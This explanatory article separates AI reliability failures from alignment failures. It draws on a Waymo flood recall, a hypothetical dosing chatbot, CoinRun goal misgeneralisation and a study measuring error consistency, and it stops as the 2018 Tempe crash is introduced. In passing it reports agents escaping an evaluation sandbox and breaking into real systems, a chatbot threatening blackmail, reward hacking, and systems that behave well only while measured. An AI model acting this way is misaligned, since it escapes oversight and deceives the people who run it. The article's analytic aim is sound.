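# AI reliability and AI alignment: how unintended errors differ from wrong goals, in self-driving cars and medical chatbots

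## What reliability and alignment mean

An AI system can cause harm by failing at its task, which is a reliability problem, or by competently pursuing a goal its makers never intended, which is an alignment problem. The two problems need different fixes, but a single accident can look like either one, as two short cases show.

On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. The car detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the notice Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator when it recalled the driving system. Salado Creek swept the car away. Crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

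The chatbot case is hypothetical. A parent enters a child's weight and asks how much of a fever medicine to give. The chatbot matter-of-factly gives a dose in milligrams that appears in no package leaflet or guideline. Harmful medical answers do occur, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

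The car and the chatbot may have failed at their tasks or pursued the wrong ones. For the car, failure seems more likely, since ending up in a creek serves no obvious purpose. But the car had detected the water, so the problem lay in what the software did next. If its design gave too much weight to keeping moving, the car correctly carried out a bad design. The recall notice leaves the cause field blank, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right. The chatbot's made-up dose also looks like a simple error, because the question had a right answer and the chatbot gave a different one. But if training rewarded confident figures over admissions of ignorance, the made-up dose was a success by the only measure used in training.

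An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a car without a human driving. It uses sensor readings to estimate what is on the road, predicts how nearby things will move, and steers and brakes accordingly. A large language model is the program that writes a chatbot's replies. Developers train it on large amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. They don't enter facts such as drug doses by hand. Bengio and colleagues point out that the aim of predicting the next word only partly overlaps with the aim of giving people accurate help.

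### Reliability

In engineering, reliability is the ability of a system to do what its users require, without failure, for a stated time under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply this definition to AI and add a requirement for clear evidence. "This chatbot is 95% accurate" gives an average over some test, and Pan and colleagues say such an average is not a claim about reliability. It doesn't specify what counts as a failure, over what period, or with which users asking which questions. They also count a refusal as reliable behaviour when the system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the question to a human, for example by replying "I don't know, ask a pharmacist."

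The simplest mathematical model assumes that failures arrive at a constant rate, λ (lambda), however old the system is. In any short interval dt, a system that still works has a probability λ·dt of failing. The probability R of having survived so far therefore shrinks in proportion to itself, dR/dt = −λR, and since every system starts out working, R(0) = 1. The solution is

R(t) = exp(−λt)

In an invented example, a driving computer fails on average once in 10,000 hours, so λ = 0.0001 per hour. Its probability of getting through a ten-hour shift without failing is exp(−0.001), or 99.9%. The probability falls to exp(−0.1), about 90.5%, over 1,000 hours and to exp(−1), about 37%, over 10,000 hours, so nearly two in three such computers fail before they reach the average lifetime. Waymo's recall covered 3,791 driving systems. If each had this computer and ran a ten-hour shift every day, the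 company should expect almost four failures a day.

A constant failure rate suits parts that break at random, but it is a poor fit for the flooded-road failure. According to the recall notice, 100% of the systems had the defect, because they all ran software with the same flaw. The flaw never shows on a dry road but may show nearly every time a car meets deep water on a fast road, so the failure rate depends mostly on how often the cars meet such roads. This is why the words "under stated conditions" matter so much. Waymo's first response was to change the conditions. On the day of the accident, it barred its cars from operating at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, and it kept working on a final remedy. The restriction made the cars more reliable within a narrower set of conditions but did not make them better at judging water.

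### Reliable systems that are unsafe

People easily mistake reliability for safety, which is freedom from unacceptable harm. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in her book *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A robotaxi that parks itself whenever it starts to rain is unreliable, but it will rarely hurt anyone. A system can also be reliable and unsafe, because every part can meet its specification while the specification itself is dangerous.

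The Boeing 787 is an example of this. Models had predicted that its lithium batteries would overheat once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two of them overheated within two weeks. At the predicted rate, almost 60,000 aircraft would have had to fly around the clock for two such events to be expected in that time. The reliability estimate was badly off, but the smoke is more instructive, because both pieces of software involved met their requirements and the requirements were unsafe. One software module controlled the fans and ducts meant to send smoke overboard. A separate power unit monitored the battery, and when it detected low voltage, it shut down various electronics, including ventilation, which left the smoke with no way out.

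Leveson told MIT News that engineers learn to treat reliability and safety as the same thing, and that the habit comes from older electromechanical systems. Those systems were simple enough to test exhaustively, so engineers could remove design errors before use, leaving only broken parts and operators' mistakes as causes of accidents. Systems that rely on software can't be tested exhaustively. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) had already treated reliability engineering as one of three general approaches to safety, alongside system safety and industrial safety engineering.

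Some people in the field are unimpressed by Leveson's argument. In *Relationship of reliability and safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, one participant remarks that a single counterexample is enough to rebut a claim about all possible systems. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, an article by someone with more than thirty years in the reliability field, quotes Leveson's sentence and argues that the two do correlate, though not directly. Both remarks are fair. A car whose brakes fail less often is safer, other things being equal. Leveson's argument applies when the brakes work perfectly but the software never uses them to stop the car, which is roughly what happened in San Antonio.

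A system with a wrong goal can run for years without a fault and do something unwanted the whole time.

### Alignment

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a deliberately narrow definition of alignment in 2018. He restated it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as "intent alignment", meaning that a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants, even if it fails. Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what her employer wants but can still misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect. If she buys apples because she thinks her employer likes them, when he actually prefers oranges, she is still aligned with him. Learning his preference would make her a better assistant without changing her alignment.

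By this definition, the car in the creek and the chatbot that gave a made-up dose may both be aligned but bad at their tasks. Bengio and colleagues describe the opposite case, a game-playing agent that was capable but misaligned. Researchers trained it to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and navigated just as skillfully to the old location. It had learned to reach that location rather than to collect the coin.

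The weak point of the definition is the word "trying". Christiano grants that it is imprecise when applied to a machine, and he warns against inferring a system's motives from its training objective. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to have as many children as they can. A harder case is a system that works out what people want by watching them, but whose assumptions about human behaviour are so poor that its conclusion is wholly unrelated to their wishes. The definition doesn't clearly settle whether this system is trying to do what they want and is mistaken about what that is, or is pursuing something else. The question barely applies to a driving system, which may have no representation of a user's wishes at all.

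Defined by behaviour, a wrong goal is a system's stable tendency to bring about something its developers did not intend. An error is an output or action that falls short of the task and serves no goal of the system's own. An observer can look for evidence of either without taking a view on what goes on inside the machine.

Other authors use "alignment" more widely. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) frames the problem as building agents that behave as the user intends, which requires them to understand the user's intentions and achieve them robustly. Both the assistant with the apples and the robotaxi fail that test. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues are closer to Christiano, defining alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. But they also describe an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user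 as misaligned "in the sense that it produced outputs no one intended". That test is so loose that the made-up dose and every software bug would also count as misalignment.

Reliability engineers, in turn, use "reliability" to cover some alignment problems. Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the network of systems and people around it. Conduct failures include breaches of authorisation, honesty and oversight, many of which an alignment researcher would want to explain by a wrong goal. Pan and colleagues include them because an engineer can specify permitted conduct, count violations and block forbidden actions without settling what the agent was trying to achieve. They advise restricting an agent's authority as if it were an untrusted service account. This is sound advice for limiting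 damage, but following it doesn't show whether the next version of the agent will behave any better.

### How the International AI Safety Report groups the risks

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both reliability problems and loss of control. The reliability problems they list are hallucinations (false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact), basic reasoning failures, failures on unfamiliar inputs, and problems with agents that use tools or work together. Loss of control means that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. They argue that this would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them in harmful ways, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. Misalignment is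 one source of that propensity, though they note that a person could also direct a system to undermine control.

Bengio and colleagues class both reliability and alignment problems as malfunctions, which they define as failures to operate as the developer or user intended. This definition separates both problems from malicious use, where the system may work just as its user wishes. But it also puts a made-up dose and a system that resists shutdown in the same category. Google DeepMind instead lists mistakes and misalignment as separate risks.

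Some incidents do not fit clearly under either reliability or alignment. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems then lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Pan and colleagues, writing later in 2026, cite cyber evaluations in which AI agents, with ordinary safeguards reduced or switched off, broke out of their nominal containment or used available network access to affect real systems. They identify failures at all four of the levels they analyze, from the agents finding a way out to weak oversight of the test environment. The faulty containment was a reliability problem whatever the agents were pursuing, but fixing it would not explain why they kept going once they were outside.

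### Why the label matters

People choose remedies for a failure based on whether they classify it as unreliability or misalignment, and the remedies that Bengio and colleagues list for the two problems have little in common. Their list for unreliability includes training on deliberately difficult inputs, tuning models for factual accuracy, trial runs in restricted environments, and retrieval, in which a model draws on an external database before it answers. These methods lower the failure rate, but none yet makes models reliable enough for critical uses. Their list for misalignment includes more varied training environments, techniques for examining a model's internal workings, AI systems that oversee other AI systems, and monitoring of the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out.

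Retrieval from a drug database would largely fix the chatbot's made-up dose if it was an error. If training had instilled a tendency to give a confident figure whatever the evidence, the database would help only where it had an entry. The chatbot would still tend to give a confident figure for a rare drug, or for a child with failing kidneys, and users who had seen a hundred correct answers would be less likely to check. Greater capability usually makes errors rarer, but it can make matters worse when the goal is wrong. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback that trains them.

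Mistaking either kind of failure for the other leads to the wrong fix. If a car cannot tell a puddle from a flood, changing its objectives does not help. It needs better sensing, more training examples of water, or a rule to stay off the road in a storm. But if the planner values arriving too highly, a better depth sensor only lets it drive through water closer to the depth the car can't handle.

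## How to tell an error from a wrong goal

To choose the right fix, an investigator has to decide whether a failure came from an error or a wrong goal, often with little evidence beyond the damage and a log file. Researchers have proposed asking what information the system had, whether it fails the same way every time, and whether it still acts skilfully while working toward the wrong result. These tests need different evidence and can give different results for the same failure.

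### What the system knew

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, separates mistakes from misalignment by whether the system knew of the harm. It divides the risks into four areas. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. A mistake is harm that the system causes without knowing it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any single one would not have prevented the harm. The areas overlap; for instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself.

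Their example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid. Unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, the agent overloads it, and the line burns out and causes a power failure. If the agent had registered the overdue maintenance and overloaded the line anyway, against its developer's intent, the same outage would count as misalignment.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues would restrict a misaligned system's access and monitor it, much as a company would with an untrusted insider. They argue that mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so more capable systems and ordinary safety engineering should address most of them. They leave mistakes out of the rest of the plan because they think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. Their bar for severe harm is high enough to exclude a self-driving car crash, because human drivers already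 cause fatal crashes regularly.

Telling an error from a wrong goal then depends on what it means for a machine to know something. Shah, Irpan and colleagues call their notion of knowledge "very expansive" in a footnote. It covers a bias that the model has picked up as a kind of instinct, and even a model that training has taught to "honestly believe" that a harmful act is good. Their fuller definition replaces knowledge with reasons. Behaviour is misaligned if the outputs cause harm for intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. The system need not be able to put the factor into words. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that tries to read a given fact from a model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the fact counts as something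 the system knew.

Extrinsic reasons lie in the outside world. For example, an AI system might tell a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral but hasn't said so. Even a thorough inspection of the model would not reveal the funeral, so the joke is a mistake.

Applying this to the power grid would take a record of everything the agent received, access to its internal activity, and a clear statement of what the developer wanted. If the maintenance log never reached the agent, the outage was a mistake. If the log reached it, investigators could show the agent many power lines, some overdue for maintenance and some not, and check whether a probe can tell the two groups apart from the agent's internal activity alone. If the probe can't, that would suggest the agent never took in the log, which is a lack of ability. If it can, that would mean the agent had the information that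 the line was overdue and overloaded it anyway.

Even if a probe finds a fact in a system, the fact may have played no part in the system's decision. A driver can read a warning sign and not have it in mind a minute later. To show that the fact mattered, investigators would have to alter the internal signal and see whether the agent's choice changed. A failed probe is weaker evidence still, since a better probe might have found the fact. Shah, Irpan and colleagues describe research on models' internal workings as immature and not yet capable of this sort of task.

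The robotaxi in San Antonio shows a related difficulty. Its software had detected the water, which counts as knowledge in one sense, so the failure looks like misalignment under the knowledge test. But the part of the system that detects water may have had no effective way to stop the part that plans the route, and an engineer would more likely call this a missing connection.

The definition also covers faults that hardly anyone would call wrong goals. Shah, Irpan and colleagues list loan software that disproportionately rejects applicants from minority groups as a case of misalignment, and they count incorrect training data among the intrinsic reasons. Suppose a typist misplaces a decimal point in a medicine leaflet, and a chatbot trained on the leaflet recommends ten times the proper dose. Taken literally, the definition makes the chatbot misaligned, because the cause lies in its training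 data. Yet the chatbot also lacks correct information, which is how the same researchers explain mistakes. Their present-day example of a mistake has the same problem. An AI system suggested adding glue to make cheese stick to pizza because it failed to recognise sarcasm, and that failure is as intrinsic to the system as the loan software's bias.

The knowledge test therefore works best when investigators can show that the decisive fact never reached the system in any form. If the system did have the fact in some form, they can conclude from the test only that misalignment is possible.

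### Whether the failure repeats

A tester without access to a chatbot's internals can ask it the same dosing question many times and compare the answers. If the dose changes from one attempt to the next, a stable aim does not easily explain the wrong answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measurement in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether capable AI will fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently. They did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

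They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Statisticians usually estimate both by retraining a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead sampled many answers from one trained model. They define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same error every time, to 1, when all of the error comes from variance.

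A made-up example shows the arithmetic. A chatbot must choose among three doses, of which the first is correct, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0). The Brier score, one of the error measures in the paper, adds up the squared differences between the model's answer and the right one. A chatbot that always picks the second dose answers (0, 1, 0), and its error is

(1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² + (0 − 0)² = 2

Its average answer is also (0, 1, 0) and nothing scatters around it, so the whole error is bias and the error-incoherence is 0.

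Another chatbot picks each dose a third of the time. It scores 0 when it happens to be right and 2 when it is wrong, which averages 4/3, or about 1.33. Its average answer is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so

bias² = (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3

The squared distance from each answer to that average is also 2/3, so the variance is 2/3 and the error-incoherence is 1/2. A chatbot that guesses at random still has some bias, because its average answer is wrong.

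### What Hägele and colleagues found

Hägele and colleagues ran the experiments in the summer of 2025 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. All of these models can write out their reasoning before answering, and stronger models have since overtaken them. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, real software bugs to fix, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers took at least 30 samples per question. For the multiple-choice tests, they made three attempts with each of ten different sets of worked examples. They also asked the leading models for a probability on every option, so that the answers could show uncertainty instead of a guess.

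The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held across all the tasks and models. Both parts of the error grew on questions that needed longer reasoning, but variance grew faster.

Long reasoning usually marks a hard question, so difficulty alone might explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues checked this by splitting the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the longer attempts were much less consistent. Telling a model to use a larger reasoning budget had a weaker, opposite effect, slightly lowering error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. When a model reasons at length without being told to, it may therefore be a sign that the model is struggling.

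Critics have pointed out that even the comparison within single questions leaves another explanation open. On some questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can make a case for any of them. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

Model size had a mixed effect on the consistency of errors. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), they made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks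 reduced their bias faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues tested ensembling, which means averaging several attempts, using 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question. As theory predicts, the variance of a group's average fell as 1/E, where E is the number of answers in the group (up to 32), and the bias did not change. In the dosing example, averaging 32 answers from the guessing chatbot cuts its variance from 0.67 to about 0.02 but leaves its bias² at 0.67. The averaged answer puts roughly a third on each dose, which at least makes it obvious that the chatbot doesn't know. The chatbot with the fixed wrong dose gives the same wrong dose after any number of attempts. Voting among models works by the same arithmetic. Ensembling is of little use when an action can't be undone, such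 as driving a car into a creek, because the action can't be repeated and averaged.

### Why a constant error need not be a goal

In the paper, Hägele and colleagues treat failures that consist mostly of bias as systematic misalignment, the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. The most serious objection to this is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time because it lacks the correct information. The chatbot with the misprinted leaflet and a broken program that answers "B" to everything would both be perfectly consistent without pursuing any goal. One of the authors accepted the point about the broken program when critics raised it.

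The critics distinguished lacking an ability from having a tendency. In the experiment with the small networks, for example, the smallest ones miss the target because they cannot compute the steps well enough, not because they prefer a different destination. Larger networks show less bias because they are more able, which is little evidence of whether a highly able system would have the right goal.

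Actions can also vary when the goal is fixed. A good poker player bluffs at random, because a predictable player loses. The goal is always to win, but a measure based on single actions would record the variation as noise.

The variance share can also be high when every failure is identical. Suppose a third chatbot gives the right dose nine times in ten and always the same wrong dose on the tenth. Its average answer is (0.9, 0.1, 0), its error is 0.2 and its bias² is only 0.02. Variance accounts for the remaining 0.18, so the error-incoherence is 90%. A system that sabotaged one job in ten, always in the same way, would get the same score.

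Critics also objected that error-incoherence measures variance as a share of total error, not the amount of error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias² of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of 99.9%, but they saw no reason to conclude that it would never pursue a harmful goal. One author replied that this would still be a much better situation, since any unintended pursuit of a harmful goal would be less likely to persist over time or across copies of the model. That reply is reasonable for ordinary failures but weaker for a system that behaves well while anyone is measuring it. The author argued that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But a test can detect that bias only if it includes the situations in which the system misbehaves.

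Some readers defended the paper. They argued that a system with robust skills and a wrong objective should fail consistently, so inconsistent failures are at least some evidence against that combination. But one of them called this evidence extremely weak, which seems about right for 2025 models tested on exam questions.

The dispute over model size was about emphasis. Critics said that larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models' in most comparisons, whereas the abstract highlighted the settings where consistency fell. An author answered that two of the three kinds of evidence pointed clearly towards less consistency in larger models, but neither is strong evidence about large language models. One is a survey in which 15 people drew up and ranked lists of animals, machines, famous humans and institutions. The other is the experiment with small networks, the largest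 of which had about 5 million parameters.

Hägele and colleagues renamed their measure from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence", conceding that the original word suggested much more than they had measured, such as muddled reasoning within a single answer. They also conceded that their blog post had overstated what the results imply for alignment. In the revised post, they describe the relation between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They still consider the results some evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals that nobody trained for. They add that a system that coherently pursues a badly chosen goal it was trained for is still a problem.

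This last point rests on a further split, which the paper by Hägele and colleagues sets out briefly:

bias = model part + specification part

The model part is the average gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded. The specification part is the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues believe the specification part was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. They worry that where developers specify the objective badly, the specification part will eventually make up most of the error, because greater capability should shrink the variance and the model part but not the specification part.

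The split is useful but doesn't isolate wrong goals, since the model part still combines ignorance with any unintended goal the model learned. The two parts can also cancel. If training rewards a dose 10 mg too high and the model falls 10 mg short of the rewarded dose, it recommends the correct dose and shows no bias. Making the model more capable would then worsen its advice by bringing it closer to the rewarded dose.

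Repetition also requires a known right answer. For safety questions without fixed options, Hägele and colleagues could measure how much the answers varied but had no sound way to measure bias. The answer key must be correct too, and they assumed it was. If the key is faulty, a model that consistently contradicts it appears to be consistently wrong.

### Whether skill survives a change of circumstances

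When conditions change, a system that is merely bad at its task should fail in recognisable ways, such as stalling, acting erratically or crashing, while a system with a wrong goal may keep working smoothly towards the wrong result.

The coin-collecting agent that Bengio and colleagues describe comes from the best-known experiment on this difference, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). They trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. In the simple video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only thing that earns points. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent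 generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching the coin or the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout training, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points on every training level. Training therefore didn't favour the intended goal, and going right was probably easier to learn. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went after it far more often.

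An agent that misses in CoinRun loses a few points, but OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its agents left the bounds of a hacking evaluation and skilfully broke into the real systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

Counting coins is a poor way to detect a wrong goal, because an agent that runs to the end of every level will bump into many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on preventing the failure, reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin on 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference is so small that it may only reflect the trained agent being better at avoiding lava and monsters. A tester who saw only the 59% might have concluded that the agent usually pursued the coin and sometimes failed to get it.

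Langosco and colleagues also had to work out which wrong goal the agent had learned, since "go right" and "go to the wall" fit the same behaviour. They made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. This suggests that the agent had learned to go right, but it had two trained components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how promising each situation is. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The actor and the critic had in effect learned different wrong goals, so even this small program had no single goal to discover.

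The researchers also proposed a formal version of the test, which compares how probable a system's path would be if the system were pursuing some goal and if it were a mechanism reacting without one. If the path is more probable under the first explanation but the system earns little reward, it has misgeneralised its goal. On a small grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability that a system heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed. For a system that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impossible outside such simple settings, because it requires listing every goal the system might have and judging how likely each one is.

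### Lacking an ability and having a tendency

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added a condition missing from the CoinRun definition. In the new situation, the system must be able to do what its developers intended, yet behave as though it were pursuing a different goal. If it could not have achieved the intended goal there, the failure is one of capability.

Researchers illustrated the difference by testing one agent under two kinds of change. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it accompanied an expert that already knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around obstacles, and kept following it despite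 repeated penalties that it could observe. Getting stuck or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1 points, but following the anti-expert earned a score well below zero, so the agent's skill made the outcome worse.

Shah, Varma and colleagues provisionally define a system as capable of a task if developers can quickly tune it to do the task well, by rewording the prompt or training it on a small number of examples. This definition gives a way to tell ignorance from a tendency, which repetition does not.

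Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong dose in all 30 attempts. Its developer then gives it a few examples of careful dosing for other drugs, with "I don't know" as the answer where no guideline exists. If the chatbot now gives the correct dose for the original drug, it already had the knowledge, and something in its training had steered it towards a different answer. If it gives the correct dose only after the developer supplies the drug's leaflet, it lacked the knowledge. The examples have to concern other drugs, because otherwise the developer is teaching it the answer. Even so, it is hard to tell whether the examples revealed an ability or created one, and more tuning makes this harder.

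A revealed tendency isn't automatically a wrong goal either. Shah, Varma and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples in which it had to ask the user for two unknown values before working out a sum. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model replied "What's 6?" The researchers describe its unintended goal as asking at least one question before answering, but one could equally say that it copied the form of the examples too closely. Their definition of a goal requires only that the behaviour fit it, not that the system have an inner aim or desire, and almost any regular error will fit some goal if the goal is worded narrowly enough. Calling the tendency a goal is useful when it predicts what the system will do in untested situations, as "go right" predicted that the CoinRun agent would pass through the wall.

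Language models pose a further problem because they keep some of their skills in almost any failure. A chatbot that invents a dose will usually still spell the drug correctly, do the arithmetic on the child's weight and write in a calm clinical tone. These skills do not show that it was competently pursuing a wrong goal, because the relevant competence is in bringing about the particular wrong outcome. An investigator could test for that by varying the drug, the patient and the quality of the available evidence, and checking whether the chatbot gives a confident figure every time. If it does so even where its other answers show that it knows no guideline exists, the case for a wrong goal becomes much stronger.

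One fault can also produce both kinds of failure. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines agents that set their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. An agent that overestimates what it can reach will choose bad targets and also be bad at reaching them. The paper accepts the division between capability and goals as a sensible description of behaviour, but correcting the agents' estimates reduced both kinds of failure.

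Testers also have to guess which change will expose the problem. Someone who varied the colour of the enemies in CoinRun but left the coin in place would have found nothing wrong. A similar difficulty can arise with language models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how further training on one narrow subject, such as harmful advice, can make a language model misaligned across many subjects. A developer who checked only that subject would miss most of the damage.

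If this test indicates a wrong goal, the system's score on its training objective helps to locate the cause. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on that objective, as the CoinRun agent did once the coin was moved. If a system does something unwanted and still scores highly, the objective is at fault. Shah, Irpan and colleagues treat misgeneralised goals and faulty objectives as the two possible sources of misalignment, and note that they can combine.

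| Test | What it needs | Points to an error | Points to a wrong goal | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: did the system know of the harm? | A record of its inputs, access to its internal activity, a statement of the developer's intent | The decisive fact never reached the system, or left no trace in it | The fact was present, affected the decision, and the system caused the harm anyway | A system can hold a fact without using it; the broad definition takes in faulty training data |
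| Repetition: does it fail the same way each time? | Many attempts at the same task (Hägele and colleagues used at least 30) and a known right answer | Answers scatter, and averaging removes much of the error | The same wrong result keeps returning, and averaging doesn't help | Ignorance is also consistent; a rare but deliberate failure looks like scatter |
| Competence under change: does it stay skilful while going wrong? | New situations that separate the intended goal from its likely substitutes | The system stalls or flails, or light tuning cannot produce the right behaviour | The system skilfully reaches the wrong outcome although it could have reached the right one | Testers may try the wrong change; a narrowly worded goal fits almost any regular error |

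## How self-driving cars make errors nobody intended

To apply these tests to a car, an investigator has to find the step where the driving software went wrong. The error often occurs well before the car does anything visibly odd. Most automated driving systems split the work into five stages: sensing, recognition, prediction, planning and control. The software runs through these stages many times a second, and each stage relies mainly on the previous stage's output.

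### One decision from sensor to brake

Suppose a car is doing 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) when a woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead and walks towards its lane.

A self-driving car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar that measures distance and speed, and lidar, a scanning laser rangefinder that produces a cloud of three-dimensional points. The car also works out where it is on a detailed map that the company prepared in advance. Low sun can blind a camera, and a parked van can hide a person from every sensor at once. Sudden roadworks can also make the map wrong, so that it no longer matches the road the sensors detect, as Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) explains.

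Recognition turns these measurements into a list of objects, each with a position, a size, a speed and a label such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle". It also matches each object to the same object a moment earlier (tracking) to build a record of its movement. This stage can miss the woman, label her a signpost, report a person who isn't there, or lose track of her and treat her as a new object.

The prediction system uses the detected objects, their past movements and the map to produce likely paths for the next few seconds. If the woman is 2.8 metres from the lane and walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second, she will enter it in two seconds, and the car will reach her in three. If the recognition system has labelled her a signpost, the prediction system will predict that she stays still.

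The planning system uses the predicted paths of other road users, the route and the traffic rules to produce a path and speed for the car. A common method is to add up penalties for collision risk, broken rules, delay and harsh braking for each candidate path, then choose the path with the lowest total. Engineers set or tune these penalties, and poorly set ones can produce a bad path even when the predictions are perfect.

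A simplified choice shows how a planning fault can look exactly like a recognition fault. Let p be the probability, according to the software, that the road ahead is impassable. Let C be the penalty for driving into an impassable road, and H the penalty for stopping in a fast lane, where another car might hit it from behind. The planner drives on whenever

p × C < H

With p = 0.3, C = 100 and H = 40, the car drives on because pC = 30, which is less than H. It would stop if better recognition raised p to 0.9, or if C were doubled to 200 with p unchanged. A car with poor recognition and a car with a badly chosen penalty therefore look the same to a bystander, who could distinguish them only by inspecting their internal numbers.

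Control turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands and corrects the car when it drifts off it. When the road is more slippery than the software assumes or the brakes respond late, control fails and the car can skid even if the planned path was sound.

A delay at any stage makes the later stages harder. To stop within 40 metres, the car has to brake at about 2.2 metres per second squared, which is an ordinary stop. If the software takes an extra second to react, the car has to brake at 3.4, and if it takes two, at 6.8, which is emergency braking.

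### When one network does the whole job

Some systems replace part or all of this chain with a single neural network trained "end to end", from sensor readings to driving. In 2016, engineers at the chip maker Nvidia trained a network to imitate human drivers by turning images from a front-facing camera directly into steering commands, without labeling the lane markings in those images.

End-to-end networks are attractive because they lose less information than systems with separate stages. In a system with separate stages, the planner never receives a shape that the recognition stage discards, however relevant it was. An end-to-end network can learn to use whatever information helps it drive.

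However, the network may contain no list of objects and no explicit penalties, so an engineer can no longer look up p and C. If the car fails to brake for the woman, an investigator can't easily tell whether the network failed to detect her or detected her and gave her too little weight. The probes and altered signals used in the knowledge test become the main way to find out. In some designs, all the stages are trained together but still produce object lists and predicted paths. That helps, but the network can list a pedestrian correctly and still base its steering on something else.

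### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published the official account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

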